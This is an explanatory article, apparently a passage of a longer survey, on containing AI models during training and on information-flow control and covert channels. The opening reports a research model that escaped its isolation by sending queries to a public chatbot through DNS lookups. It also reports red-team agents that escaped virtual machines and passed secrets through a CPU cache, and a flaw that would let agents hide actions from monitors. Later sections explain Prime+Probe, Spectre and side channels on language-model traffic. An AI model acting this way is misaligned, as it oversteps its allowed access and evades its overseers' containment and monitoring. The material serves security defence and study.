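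OpenAI also cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. It built them what it calls an offline world, a large indexed store of saved web pages. Agents there still have browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, but they may communicate only with authorised agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation.

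Fetching a live web page sends a request to the site, and a program can put a message in that request, much as it can in a name lookup. A model can read saved pages without sending anything out, because its requests go only to a server inside the perimeter. The protection would fail if that server fetched missing pages from the live web. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 recommend running test attacks on every service a model could access, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the internet cache as one example.

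The offline world was already in use on 20 September, when a research model got around its isolation through DNS. The model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. According to Diario TI, the search tool returned nothing useful and the model's attempts to reach search engines directly failed. The model then discovered that the environment's DNS resolver forwarded lookups to the outside, and used those lookups to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had fixed the same kind of gap in ChatGPT seven months earlier.

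Monitoring worked better than containment. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that an alert went out less than twelve minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model continued for nearly two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for eleven days and added two independent blocks. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that either block would have prevented this access. The resolver now accepts only approved domains and query types.

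OpenAI announced the offline policy publicly on 23 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three layers of containment:

- Sandboxes restrict what the model has permission to do.
- Virtual machines separate its workload from the underlying computer.
- Network and cloud perimeters cut the entire cluster of computers off from the internet.

After the July incident, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. These connections help people supervise the model, but they can also give it a way to send information out. For instance, the content of a log entry depends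 partly on what the model does.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack isolated copies of this infrastructure. The agents escaped from virtual machines, passed secrets between separate virtual machines through a shared processor cache, and found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had limited internet access. Researchers had given them source code and configuration details, which a model in training might lack. OpenAI maintains, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces, that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors. They found fewer flaws as the exercise went on, but OpenAI expects future models to discover others.

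One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression library used by many programs, including Envoy, which relays and filters network traffic. An attacker could run code on an affected system by sending it malicious compressed data. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February 2026, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until October. An operator who filters outbound traffic with a program that uses such a library has made the library part of the trusted computing base, possibly without knowing it is there.

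Most of the evidence for the new defences comes from OpenAI, although public vulnerability records and patches support parts of its account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several more vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

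In August OpenAI wrote that stricter security for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run monitored models. The simulated attacks used hundreds of billions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in the summer, before the September suspension, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

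### Would unplugging the machines be better?

OpenAI's training clusters are isolated by software and network rules, not by an air gap. Vaughan said the same of the environment that failed in July, where "internet off" was a setting on a shared cloud computer. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), almost every post by one of OpenAI's security engineers, who posts anonymously, drew five to ten comments urging the company to disconnect its models. The engineer answered that training requires many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* notes that the engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable problem.

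Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that disconnecting the data centres would practically require research teams to live inside them, wherever they are. He also questioned whether the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. His second objection would be weaker if every leading developer had to do the same, but the researchers would still have to move.

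Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, raised a different doubt on a podcast in September 2026. He argued that models on air-gapped machines might still be able to communicate, because the machines could signal to each other through heat. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He’s Right*, agrees that this is physically possible but thinks more realistic threats deserve attention first. Heat can only carry a signal to nearby equipment. It might connect two isolated machines in the same room, but the data would still need another route out of the building. Adler's objection is more serious for a company deciding whether to disconnect its data centres.

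The US research institute RAND has proposed something close to disconnection for a narrower purpose. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that run trained models and protect them from the most capable foreign states. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts that communicate through one-way data diodes and mathematically verified protocols. RAND believes such facilities could be built with existing technology and recommends them for national security and emergency response. It concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. Fixed software would be a particular obstacle in training, where thousands of researchers keep changing the environments.

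Vaughan would disconnect only systems whose takeover could endanger many lives, such as power grids, waterworks and air traffic control. He would also keep AI out of those networks, because an air gap does not protect against an AI system that the operator has installed inside it.

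## How does information-flow control track secrets through a program?

Isolation limits where a program can send data but doesn't check what the data contains. Information-flow control tracks the data itself by giving every piece a label that records how secret it is. Anything the program computes from that data gets a label at least as restrictive. When the tax program tries to send a bill to the vendor, the system can decide whether to allow it from the bill's label alone.

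### Labels that form a lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) describes the properties a set of labels needs for information-flow control to work. A policy consists of the labels and a relation between them, where A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The simplest useful policy has two labels, public and secret. Data may flow from public to secret, or between places with the same label, but not from secret to public.

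When a program combines two values labeled A and B, the result gets the *join* of their labels, A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label that both may flow to. If the only labels are public and secret, the join is secret if either label is secret.

Two labels are too few for a customer who wants her accountant to see her wages but not her medical bills. She can instead make each label a set of permitted readers. Data may flow from A to B only if everyone who may read B may also read A, so a copy may have fewer readers than the original but no new ones. The join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. If she and her accountant may read her wages, and she and her doctor may read her medical bills, only she may read a figure computed from both. The least restrictive label lists everyone, and the most restrictive lists nobody.

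Denning's example uses sets of properties, such as medical, financial and criminal. A record that combines medical and financial information may go only to places marked with both properties, so the join is the union of the sets.

In each of these policies, the labels form a lattice. There are finitely many of them, one may flow to all the others, and any two have a join. Denning argued that these conditions follow from what it means for information to flow. If A may flow to B and B to C, A must be allowed to flow to C, because a program could move the data there in two permitted steps. Similarly, a policy that permits `c := a + b` has to permit `c := a`, since a program can set b to 0.

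These conditions let a checker examine a program one operation at a time, because a sequence of secure operations is itself secure. They also allow a less strict form of confinement than Lampson's, which requires the tax program to erase everything between calls. The system can instead let the program keep data labeled public, such as this year's tax rates.

Labels can also record integrity, which is how much someone trusts the source of the data. Trusted data may flow into untrusted places, but not the reverse. The customer might use this to stop an imported bank statement from changing the account that receives her refund.

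### Reading and writing by whole processes

The Bell–LaPadula model of 1973 came from MITRE, a US research organisation, and enforces a lattice policy of the kind used by the military, as Sandhu (1993) explains in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*. Each process has a clearance, p, which is one of the labels. In Denning's notation, the rules are:

- A process may read an object labelled A only if A → p.
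- A process may write to an object labelled B only if p → B.

People usually shorten these to "no read up" and "no write down". Together they ensure that A → B whenever a process reads from the first object and writes to the second, whatever its code does in between. Unlike ordinary file permissions, they give the process no discretion over sharing what it has read.

Both rules are necessary. Denning concluded from a published description of ADEPT-50, an early time-sharing system, that a process with top-secret clearance could write to an existing file with a lower label. It could therefore copy a top-secret file into an unclassified one.

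The rules also block harmless messages. A tax program with secret clearance could not send the vendor anything, even a request for current tax rates, because the system treats everything the process writes as something that may depend on everything it has read. To permit such a request, the system has to track data inside the program.

### Checking the program in advance

Denning proposed that a compiler could check every flow in a program before it runs. In *A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (1996), Volpano, Smith and Irvine turned that proposal into a type system and proved that it works. Programming languages normally use types to prevent mistakes such as adding a number to a word, but in this system the types are labels. Each variable has a fixed label. The checker also gives each command a type, written τ cmd, which guarantees that the command assigns only to variables labelled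 τ or higher.

The two central rules are:

- **Assignment.** If the variable x and the expression e both have label τ, then `x := e` has type τ cmd.
- **Branching.** If the condition e has label τ, and the commands c and c′ both have type τ cmd, then `if e then c else c′` has type τ cmd.

The checker may treat an expression as more secret than it is, so public data can flow into a secret variable even though their labels differ. It may also lower the type of a command, because a command that assigns only to secret variables assigns only to variables that are public or higher.

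The checker rejects `if h then l := 1 else l := 0` when h is secret and l is public. The condition is secret and the checker cannot lower its level, so both branches need the type secret cmd. But each branch assigns to l, so its type is public cmd, which the checker cannot raise. No choice of τ therefore satisfies the branching rule. If l were secret, both branches would have type secret cmd and the checker would accept the program.

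Volpano and colleagues proved that any program the checker accepts satisfies the plain version of noninterference, which compares only runs that finish. Earlier proof attempts had attached labels to values as the program ran and shown that the analysis matched those labels, which left open whether the labels were right. Volpano and colleagues instead compared ordinary runs without labels. In *A Correctness Proof for the Volpano/Smith Security Typing System* (2008), Snelting and Wasserrab later formally proved the same result for a simple language without threads.

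The proof also justifies accepting some code that appears to leak secrets. A program may test a secret and, inside each branch, create a temporary public variable that holds 1 in one branch and 0 in the other. The secret flows into that variable, but the branching rule forbids both branches from assigning to public variables that outlast them, so the information can't leak any further.

Denning noted that checking a program before it runs does not slow it down, and that a rejected program never runs, so it cannot leak data. But the guarantee applies only to the program as written. If the compiler fails to check array bounds, for example, the running program may write to memory that its code never refers to.

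### A label for the program counter

A system can also check flows while the program runs. J. S. Fenton designed an abstract computer for this purpose, the Data Mark Machine, which Denning describes. Its main innovation was to label the program counter, the register that tracks the next instruction. That label, pc, records how secret the data was that led the program to its current instruction.

The machine handles a branch as follows:

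1. On entering the branch, it saves the current value of pc and replaces it with the join of pc and the condition's label.
2. Before each assignment to a variable b, it joins pc with the labels of all the values involved. If the result may not flow to b's label, it skips the assignment.
3. On leaving the branch, it restores the saved value of pc.

In `if h then l := 1 else l := 0`, pc becomes secret as soon as the machine tests h. The constants 1 and 0 are public, but the join of either one's label with pc is secret, so the machine skips the assignment in whichever branch it takes. Whatever h is, l keeps the value it had before the test.

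Fenton proved that when every variable's label is fixed, the machine can ignore the branch that the program doesn't take. This is consistent with the earlier result that a monitor cannot determine exactly which programs leak from a single run. The machine changes what the program does so that neither branch can affect l, which doesn't require determining whether the original program leaks.

Skipping assignments can create a new leak if the machine logs them. Denning pointed out that a program could reveal a secret number x by causing x violations, which the program's owner could count in the log. A system can avoid this by not recording violations, or by recording them only above some limit, but that makes honest programs harder to debug.

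### When labels change during a run

Fixed labels are inconvenient because a variable may hold public data at one moment and secret data the next. Taint tracking instead propagates labels from the inputs to every value computed from them as the program runs, so a variable's label changes with its contents. The obvious way to handle branches is to label a variable secret whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch whose condition depends on secret data.

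That doesn't work. Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, show why with a program in which x is secret and y and z are public and start out true:

`if x then y := false`
`if y then z := false`

| | x is false | x is true |
|---|---|---|
| After the first line | y is true, public | y is false, secret |
| After the second line | z is false, public | z is true, public |

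If x is true, the first line sets y to false and raises its label. The second line then does nothing, so z stays true and public. If x is false, the first line does nothing and y stays public. The second line then sets z to false, but because y is labeled public, the system doesn't raise z's label. Either way, z ends up equal to x and still has a public label.

The tracker raises labels only when the program assigns something, so the information escapes through the assignment that doesn't happen. Repeating this for each bit would copy a secret of any length. Fenton found essentially the same example in the 1970s. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, describe labels that change in this naive way as a high-bandwidth covert channel.

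In Denning's solution, the compiler helps the tracker by working out which variables a branch might change and inserting an instruction that raises their labels afterwards, whether or not the program took the branch. In the example, y becomes secret after the first line in both cases, and z becomes secret after the second. This requires analysing the whole program, which is difficult in a language such as JavaScript, where much depends on what happens at run time.

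The *no-sensitive-upgrade* remedy needs no such analysis. It stops the program whenever the program tries to assign to a public variable inside a secret branch. In the example, the program stops at `y := false`, before the second line, if x is true, and finishes normally if x is false. Someone who can see whether the program stopped still learns x, so the method provides only the plain version of noninterference. But a stopped program can't go on to copy the remaining bits of a longer secret into public variables.

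The method also stops programs that leak nothing. One of Austin and Flanagan's examples sets y to true, changes it to false if x is true, then sets it back to true in either case and returns it. The program would always return true, but the method stops it whenever x is true. Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues point out that the method stops a program even if the program never uses the variable again.

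Austin and Flanagan's alternative, *permissive upgrade*, adds a third label for "partially leaked" data, meaning data that would have been public if the secret had been different. A program may assign to y in the secret branch, which gives y this label. It stops only if it later uses y in a sensitive way, such as testing it in another branch. The program that sets y back to true now finishes, while the program that copies x into z stops at the second line. Every run that finishes under no-sensitive-upgrade also finishes under permissive upgrade.

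A programmer can prevent the remaining stops by marking y as secret just before the test, so that it has the same label in every run. Austin and Flanagan suggest letting the system find where these marks are needed while people use the program. Until it has found them, it does not guarantee that secrets stay secret.

Russo and Sabelfeld show in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* that when labels are fixed, a sound run-time monitor can accept more programs than a static checker, which analyzes programs in advance. When labels can change, no purely run-time monitor can be sound and accept every program that a comparable static analysis accepts as well as some that it rejects, because the static analysis can also examine branches that the program doesn't take.

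### Labels in the operating system

A customer who downloads a finished program usually can't check its source code or rewrite it. An operating system can still label processes and files and check what passes between them, however large or badly written the program is.

Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues describe HiStar, an experimental operating system built for information-flow control, in *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*. Their main example is ClamAV, a virus scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code. The scanner has to read a user's private files, and a separate update program has to use the network to fetch descriptions of new viruses. On Linux, a hostile scanner could pass data to the updater through a temporary file, by choosing which network ports to open, or by changing the name it shows in the list of running processes.

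In HiStar, any process can create a category of secrecy, which it then owns. A small program called `wrap` creates one and starts the scanner with a label in that category. The network and the updater lack the label, so the kernel blocks the scanner and any helper programs it starts from conveying information to them. Only `wrap`, as the category's owner, can remove the label, and it does so to show the scanner's result to the user.

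The user must therefore trust HiStar's kernel and the 110-line `wrap`, but not the scanner. Zeldovich and colleagues state the general guarantee that if data in one object affects a less restricted object, an owner of each category that separates them must have taken part. Even the system administrator has no special right to remove other people's labels.

This protection added no measurable time to scanning a 100-megabyte file, which took 18.7 seconds on Linux and on HiStar, with or without `wrap`. Other work was slower on HiStar. Compiling HiStar's kernel took 6.2 seconds, compared with 4.7 on Linux. Starting a trivial program in the usual Unix way and waiting for it to finish took about seven times as long as on Linux, partly because HiStar made 317 system calls and Linux made nine. With a faster method designed for HiStar, it took less than three times as long.

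Flume adds similar labels to Linux, so people can keep their existing system. In *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007) tested it on MoinMoin, a wiki program with about 91,000 lines of code. MoinMoin's code checked in 41 places whether a user could read a page, and forgetting one of these checks could expose private pages. In the Flume version, a security module of about a thousand lines starts a separate process for each request and labels it based on what that user may see. Krohn and colleagues also changed about a thousand lines of MoinMoin itself.

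They confirmed that two known access-control bugs, still present in the code they had inherited, could no longer reveal private data. The modified wiki was 43% slower at reading pages and 34% slower at writing them. They attribute the slowdown mostly to running Flume as an ordinary program outside the kernel. A larger disadvantage is that Flume's trusted computing base includes all of Linux, which makes it many times bigger than HiStar's. A bug that gives an attacker full privileges on the machine defeats Flume completely.

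### Labels in the programming language

An operating system usually treats a process as a single unit. If the tax program reads both public rates and secret wages, the system has to treat everything the program writes afterwards as if it contained the wages. Jif, an extension of Java, instead labels individual variables and checks flows between them.

Jif is based on Myers and Liskov's decentralised label model. In that model, a label contains a policy for each owner of the data, and each policy lists the readers its owner allows. Someone may read the data only if every owner allows it. Joining two labels keeps all the policies from both. An owner can relax their own policy but nobody else's, so the system doesn't need a central security officer to approve releases.

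Suppose the tax program combines the customer's wages with the vendor's confidential tables. The result has two policies, the customer's, which lets only her read it, and the vendor's, which lets only the vendor read it, so at first neither can. The vendor can then remove its own policy from the finished tax return so that the customer can read it, but it can't remove the customer's policy, so it can't read the return.

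Krohn and colleagues note that Jif can give the right to relax a policy to a particular function, while Flume has to give it to an entire process. They also note that programmers have to rewrite an application in Jif, whereas Flume can run most existing code unchanged. Jif does most of its checking at compile time, so the extra work falls mainly on programmers. Anyone who runs a Jif program has to trust its compiler, the Java runtime and the operating system, as well as the functions that can relax policies.

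*Laminar*, which describes a system that combines language-level and operating-system labels, notes that language-level labels give no guarantees about files and network sockets. Operating-system labels cover these but are inefficient at tracking information through a program's own data structures.

### Label creep

Labels tend to become more restrictive as a program runs, because joins can add restrictions but never remove them. This problem is called label creep. *HiStar*, a set of course questions from the University of Washington, gives the example of a web server that has to take on Alice's secrecy tag to read her files. If the server then reads Bob's files, it carries both tags and can't send even an unrelated page to Alice without Bob's consent. After enough requests, it carries so many tags that it can't send anything to anyone.

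Some early systems made this worse by design. In ADEPT-50, a process's label rose with every file it opened and never fell. Flume's wiki avoids the problem for ordinary pages by using a new process for each request, which ends before it can accumulate other people's tags. But Krohn and colleagues did not get features such as the search index and hit counters to work, because they pass information through files that all users share, which Flume treats as an attempted leak.

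A system should not lower labels automatically, because a label change can itself carry information. In Denning's example, a file's label rises and a user can no longer see the file. The program and the user can agree in advance that the file's disappearance means 0. HiStar and Flume therefore change a process's label only when the process requests it, and they check each request. Krohn and colleagues regard labels that change without such a request as covert channels.

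### Letting information out on purpose

Declassification, or authorised release, remedies label creep, and even a virus scanner needs it to report a result. In these systems, the part that declassifies is small enough to inspect, as with `wrap` and the wiki's security module. The rest of the program can be wrong without leaking anything through labelled data.

However, adding declassification weakens what anyone can prove. Volpano and colleagues considered Palsberg and Ørbæk's similar operator, which turns untrusted data into trusted data. They found it useful in practice, but their theorem doesn't hold for a language that includes it, and they thought it hard to say what the checker would still guarantee. An operator that makes secrets public has the same problem. A proof can show that information leaves only through that operator, but it can't show that the information released is harmless.

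One way an attacker can exploit this is to control what reaches the declassifier. If the customer authorises the release of a variable called `amount_owed`, a hostile tax program can store her wages in it first.

Repeated queries can also leak a secret, since each answer from a password checker gives away a little about the password. HiStar's login allows even a malicious service to reveal at most one bit about the password a user types. It also limits the number of guesses for each login attempt it records.

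Declassifiers can also be easy to overlook. To run ordinary Unix programs, HiStar provides optional gates that let a labelled process notify unlabelled ones when it has finished, needs more storage or has created a file. The file-creation gate releases the file's name, and a hostile program can put data in that name. Zeldovich and colleagues suggest allowing this gate only where the concern is accidental disclosure. `wrap` doesn't provide the standard gate for the scanner's category.

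Integrity labels offer some protection against attackers who influence a declassifier from outside. In Flume, a program with the right to declassify can refuse to run for any process whose integrity is too low and can limit which kinds of secrets it will handle. These restrictions make a declassifier harder to trick with files an attacker supplies, although it may still have bugs.

### What has no label

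A label can restrict only the flows that the system tracks. Denning's model covers files, variables, messages and similar objects, but explicitly excludes covert channels such as a program's effect on system load. In Flume, processes can still signal to each other by using up disk space or storage quotas, because the underlying file system is shared and does not label either one. HiStar assigns quotas to its objects to prevent programs from exhausting the disk, but a labelled program can still change how quickly other programs respond by varying its use of the processor.

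Krohn and colleagues assume that programs don't leak through timing, and say that every existing system of this kind has timing channels. Volpano, Smith and Irvine's rules also allow timing leaks. They accept `while h > 0 do h := h - 1`, which takes longer when the secret `h` is larger. HiStar's `wrap` stops the virus scanner after a certain time, which limits how much it can leak through timing but does not prevent the leak.

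## How can timing and shared hardware carry data out?

A program can send data through any hardware it shares with a receiver, because one program's use of the hardware changes how quickly the hardware works for the other. Lampson's load leak did this through the processor and disks of a time-shared machine. Modern processors allow much faster leaks. They contain several small memories that speed up work by recording recent activity, and programs in separate virtual machines often share them. An information-flow system's labels don't cover these memories.

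### Sending a bit through the cache

A processor reads data much faster from its cache than from main memory, where a read can take several hundred clock cycles. A program can't look at another program's data in the cache, but it can time its own reads to work out whether its own data is still there.

A cache consists of many sets. Each address in memory belongs to one set, and each set has room for only a few blocks of data, so loading a new block into a full set pushes an old one out. Suppose that the tax program and a program belonging to the vendor run in separate virtual machines on the same processor. They can send a bit as follows:

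1. The vendor's program fills one set with its own data.
2. To send a 1, the tax program reads enough data of its own from the same set to push the vendor's data out. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The vendor's program reads its data again and times the read. A slow read means 1 and a fast one means 0.

Researchers call this technique Prime+Probe. The two programs share no files or memory, and neither makes a request that the hypervisor could refuse.

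The vendor's program needs a clock to tell a slow read from a fast one. If the system doesn't provide a precise clock, the program can often make one by running a second thread that only counts.

The two programs also have to agree on when one bit ends and the next begins. In the file-lock leak, two extra files served this purpose. Virtual machines in a cloud have no common clock, and the hypervisor may pause either program at any moment without the other detecting it. The receiver misses bits while it is paused, and if the sender is paused, the receiver keeps measuring and records zeros that were never sent.

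### Sharing a machine with a stranger

The vendor first has to get a program onto the customer's machine. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) showed how to do this in Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines. They could infer from internal network addresses roughly where a target was running and what type of machine it used. In one experiment, they launched their own target and, within five minutes, twenty more virtual machines from another account. In 12 of 30 attempts, one of the twenty landed on the target's physical machine, at a cost of a few dollars. In another experiment, the success rate was still the same two days after the targets had started.

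Once two of their virtual machines shared hardware, Ristenpart and colleagues could send messages between them. The cache carried about 0.2 bits per second, enough to leak a nine-digit taxpayer number in two and a half minutes. The memory bus, which connects the processor to main memory, carried 0.006 bits per second, and the disk 0.0005, though they had not tried to speed up either one. They pointed out that such channels matter mainly when a sandbox or an information-flow system is supposed to prevent two programs from communicating, since otherwise the programs could use the network.

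The same measurements also revealed the activity of programs that weren't cooperating. Ristenpart and colleagues could estimate how much traffic a neighbouring web server received. On a test machine set up like those in Amazon's EC2, they also detected when someone typed, missing 5% of keystrokes and timing the rest to within about 13 milliseconds. According to earlier research, that is precise enough to help recover a password from the rhythm of the typing. On EC2, the attack would have worked only part of the time, because the hypervisor kept moving virtual machines between the processor's cores.

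Other programs also use the cache, and their activity adds noise to the channel. Xu and colleagues had found that adding a third virtual machine cut their channel's speed from 215 to 81 bits per second and raised its error rate from about 5% to 28%. Some researchers hoped such noise would drown out any signal, but in *Hello from the Other Side* (2017), Maurice, Weber and colleagues overcame it with methods from wireless networks, which face similar interference.

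In their design, the receiver asks for each piece of the message by number, and the sender repeats that piece until the receiver asks for the next. If the hypervisor pauses the receiver, the sender is still repeating the right piece when the receiver resumes. Each piece also includes a count of its zeros, so the receiver can detect any extra zeros it recorded while the sender was paused. An error-correcting code, which takes up a tenth of the message, repairs most of the remaining mistakes.

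| Channel | Conditions | Bits per second | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache, Ristenpart and colleagues | Amazon's cloud | 0.2 | – |
| Cache, Xu and colleagues | Virtual machines, quiet | 215 | 5.12% |
| Cache, Xu and colleagues | Virtual machines, third one added | 81 | 28% |
| Cache, Maurice and colleagues | Amazon's cloud, no added load | 362,000 | 0% |
| Cache, Maurice and colleagues | Amazon's cloud, heaviest load | 274,000 | 0% |

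Maurice and colleagues tested the channel by sending nine megabytes of image data. At the higher speed, it could leak the taxpayer numbers of a million customers in under a minute and a half. It was reliable enough to carry SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer. The heaviest load prevented the two programs from finding a part of the cache to use, so the researchers started that load after the programs had found one. The channel worked only between cores of the same processor.

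In a test, OpenAI agents were asked to pass made-up secrets between virtual machines through a shared cache, and they did so, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* (2026).

### Secrets from code that should never have run

A program can leak data through a side channel without cooperating with the attacker. If an encryption routine looks up table entries at positions that depend on its key, anyone who probes the cache can learn something about the key from which cache sets the routine uses. Before 2018, known attacks of this kind revealed only what a program did in normal operation. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) explains that an analyst could therefore judge the risk from the algorithm and the data it processed.

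*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin et al., 2018) showed that this was no longer enough. The attacks exploit *speculative execution*, in which a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts doing it early. When a test depends on data still on its way from memory, the processor predicts the outcome from past behaviour and carries on. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results and goes back. Designers had assumed that wrong predictions did not harm security, because the discarded results never reached the program.

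One attack works on code like this, where the attacker chooses x:

`if (x < array1_size) y = array2[array1[x] * 256];`

The test is there to prevent the program from reading past the end of `array1`. The attacker gets around it in five steps:

1. The attacker runs the code several times with permitted values of x, so that the processor comes to predict that the test will pass.
2. The attacker makes sure that `array1_size` is not in the cache, then supplies an x so large that `array1[x]` refers to a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory.
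3. While the processor waits for `array1_size`, it guesses that the test will pass. It reads the secret byte and loads the part of `array2` whose position corresponds to the byte's value.
4. When `array1_size` arrives, the processor discards the results, but the part of `array2` that it loaded stays in the cache.
5. The attacker works out which of the 256 possible parts is now in the cache, which gives the value of the byte.

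Repeating this with other values of x reveals the rest of the program's memory. Even data that a program stores but never uses in a computation is at risk.

Code like this can be correct by the rules of its programming language, under which the line after a failed test doesn't run. Proofs and type checkers like those described earlier rely on those rules. Kocher and colleagues noted that Spectre also breaks the assumptions behind many other protections, including separate processes and containers. They read the entire memory of a test program, and their JavaScript code read data from the browser process running it. A confined program can therefore attack its own process to read data that the sandbox hides from it. The attacks worked on Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

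### From a virtual machine to its host

Processor makers and operating system developers have since tried to stop one program's behaviour from influencing the processor's predictions for another. VMScape, an attack that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in September 2025, exploited a gap in those protections. A virtual machine, or guest, runs on a host, where an ordinary program such as QEMU imitates the guest's disks and other devices. The protections covered the host's kernel but not QEMU.

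According to the researchers' summary, quoted by Openwall (2025), the branch predictor in every generation of AMD's Zen processors up to Zen 5 could not distinguish the host's code from the guest's. A guest could therefore set up wrong predictions that the processor would later follow while running QEMU. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* also lists several families of Intel processors as affected, including Alder Lake and newer families.

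Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* reports that the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second on Zen 4 processors. According to SecurityWeek's *VMScape*, the researchers found and extracted a disk-encryption key in less than twenty minutes. Copying a key at 32 bytes per second takes only a second or two, so nearly all of that time must have gone into preparing the attack and finding the key.

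The attack can be useful even if QEMU holds nothing worth stealing. The Linux kernel documentation warns that an ordinary program inside a guest may be able to use the hypervisor to attack the guest's own kernel. So if the tax program ran in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, software outside that machine might cause the sandbox to fail.

According to NIST's *CVE-2025-40300 Detail*, Linux now clears the stored predictions after a guest stops running and before the processor returns to a program such as QEMU. This slows common workloads only slightly, but the slowdown is greater when a guest often makes the host switch to QEMU. According to Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE*, full clearing works on all affected Intel processors, though other methods may be faster on some of them.

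### Signals between disconnected machines

A disconnected machine can still leak data through its physical effects on its surroundings, even though it shares no processor with the receiver. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have demonstrated many ways to do this. In BitWhisper, one computer heats up by running heavy computations, and another up to 40 centimetres away detects the change with its own temperature sensors. At one to eight bits per hour, sending a taxpayer number would take at least three and a half hours. AirHopper makes a computer's display cable emit radio signals that a phone can pick up from up to seven metres away, at 13 to 60 bytes per second.

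Attackers usually find it hard to get their code onto a disconnected machine, but the tax vendor doesn't have this problem because the customer installs the program herself.

### Watching a language model reply

Companies that run language models serve many customers from the same machines and send replies over networks that other people can watch. A customer who asks a model about her taxes may therefore leak information to other customers and to anyone who can observe her connection.

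A shared prompt cache can reveal one customer's prompts to another. The cache stores work that the model has already done on earlier prompts, so the server replies sooner when a new prompt starts with the same text as a stored one. Some services also reuse work for prompts with a similar meaning. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) summarises research by Zheng and colleagues showing that an attacker on the same server can send guesses and infer from the response times what other people have asked. A provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, but the model then has to repeat work that customers could have shared.

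Encryption hides a message's content from someone watching the network, but not its size. With the usual methods, the encrypted version is longer than the original by a fixed amount. Many language model services send each token of a reply as soon as the model produces it, so the size of each packet reveals the length of the token inside. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences from sequences of these lengths.

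The timing of a reply also carries information. Some services speed up their models with methods that produce predictable text faster than unpredictable text. Carlini and Nasr used the resulting differences in timing to infer properties of prompts and replies. Zhang and colleagues used only the total time, which is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. In a translation service, the number of tokens can reveal the output language, because some languages take more tokens than others.

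McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tested whether an observer could pick out everyone who asks about a particular topic. They chose the legality of money laundering and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

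For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how many of the conversations it flags are targets. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. Google's Gemini models scored between 81.9% and 84.0%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71.2% and 77.5%. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that these services may send more tokens in each packet, though they also consider differences in the models.

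They also estimated how well an observer would do if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic, as might be the case for an internet provider watching all its customers. For 17 models, they calculated that the observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without any false alarms. This second result is less certain, because a test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions can't rule out a false alarm for one in every 10,000 unrelated conversations. At that rate, there would be about one false alarm for every target conversation, so an observer who found a fifth of the targets would get about five false alarms for each correct one. The experiment also covered only one topic and only single questions.

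McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes. Random padding adds a varying number of bytes to the packets, batching sends several tokens at a time, and packet injection adds dummy packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it. They reported the problem to providers, some of which introduced initial countermeasures. A complete fix would resemble Lampson's enforcement, with the service sending equal-sized packets at equal intervals and making every reply last equally long. This would waste capacity and make short answers slow.

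### Looking for channels systematically

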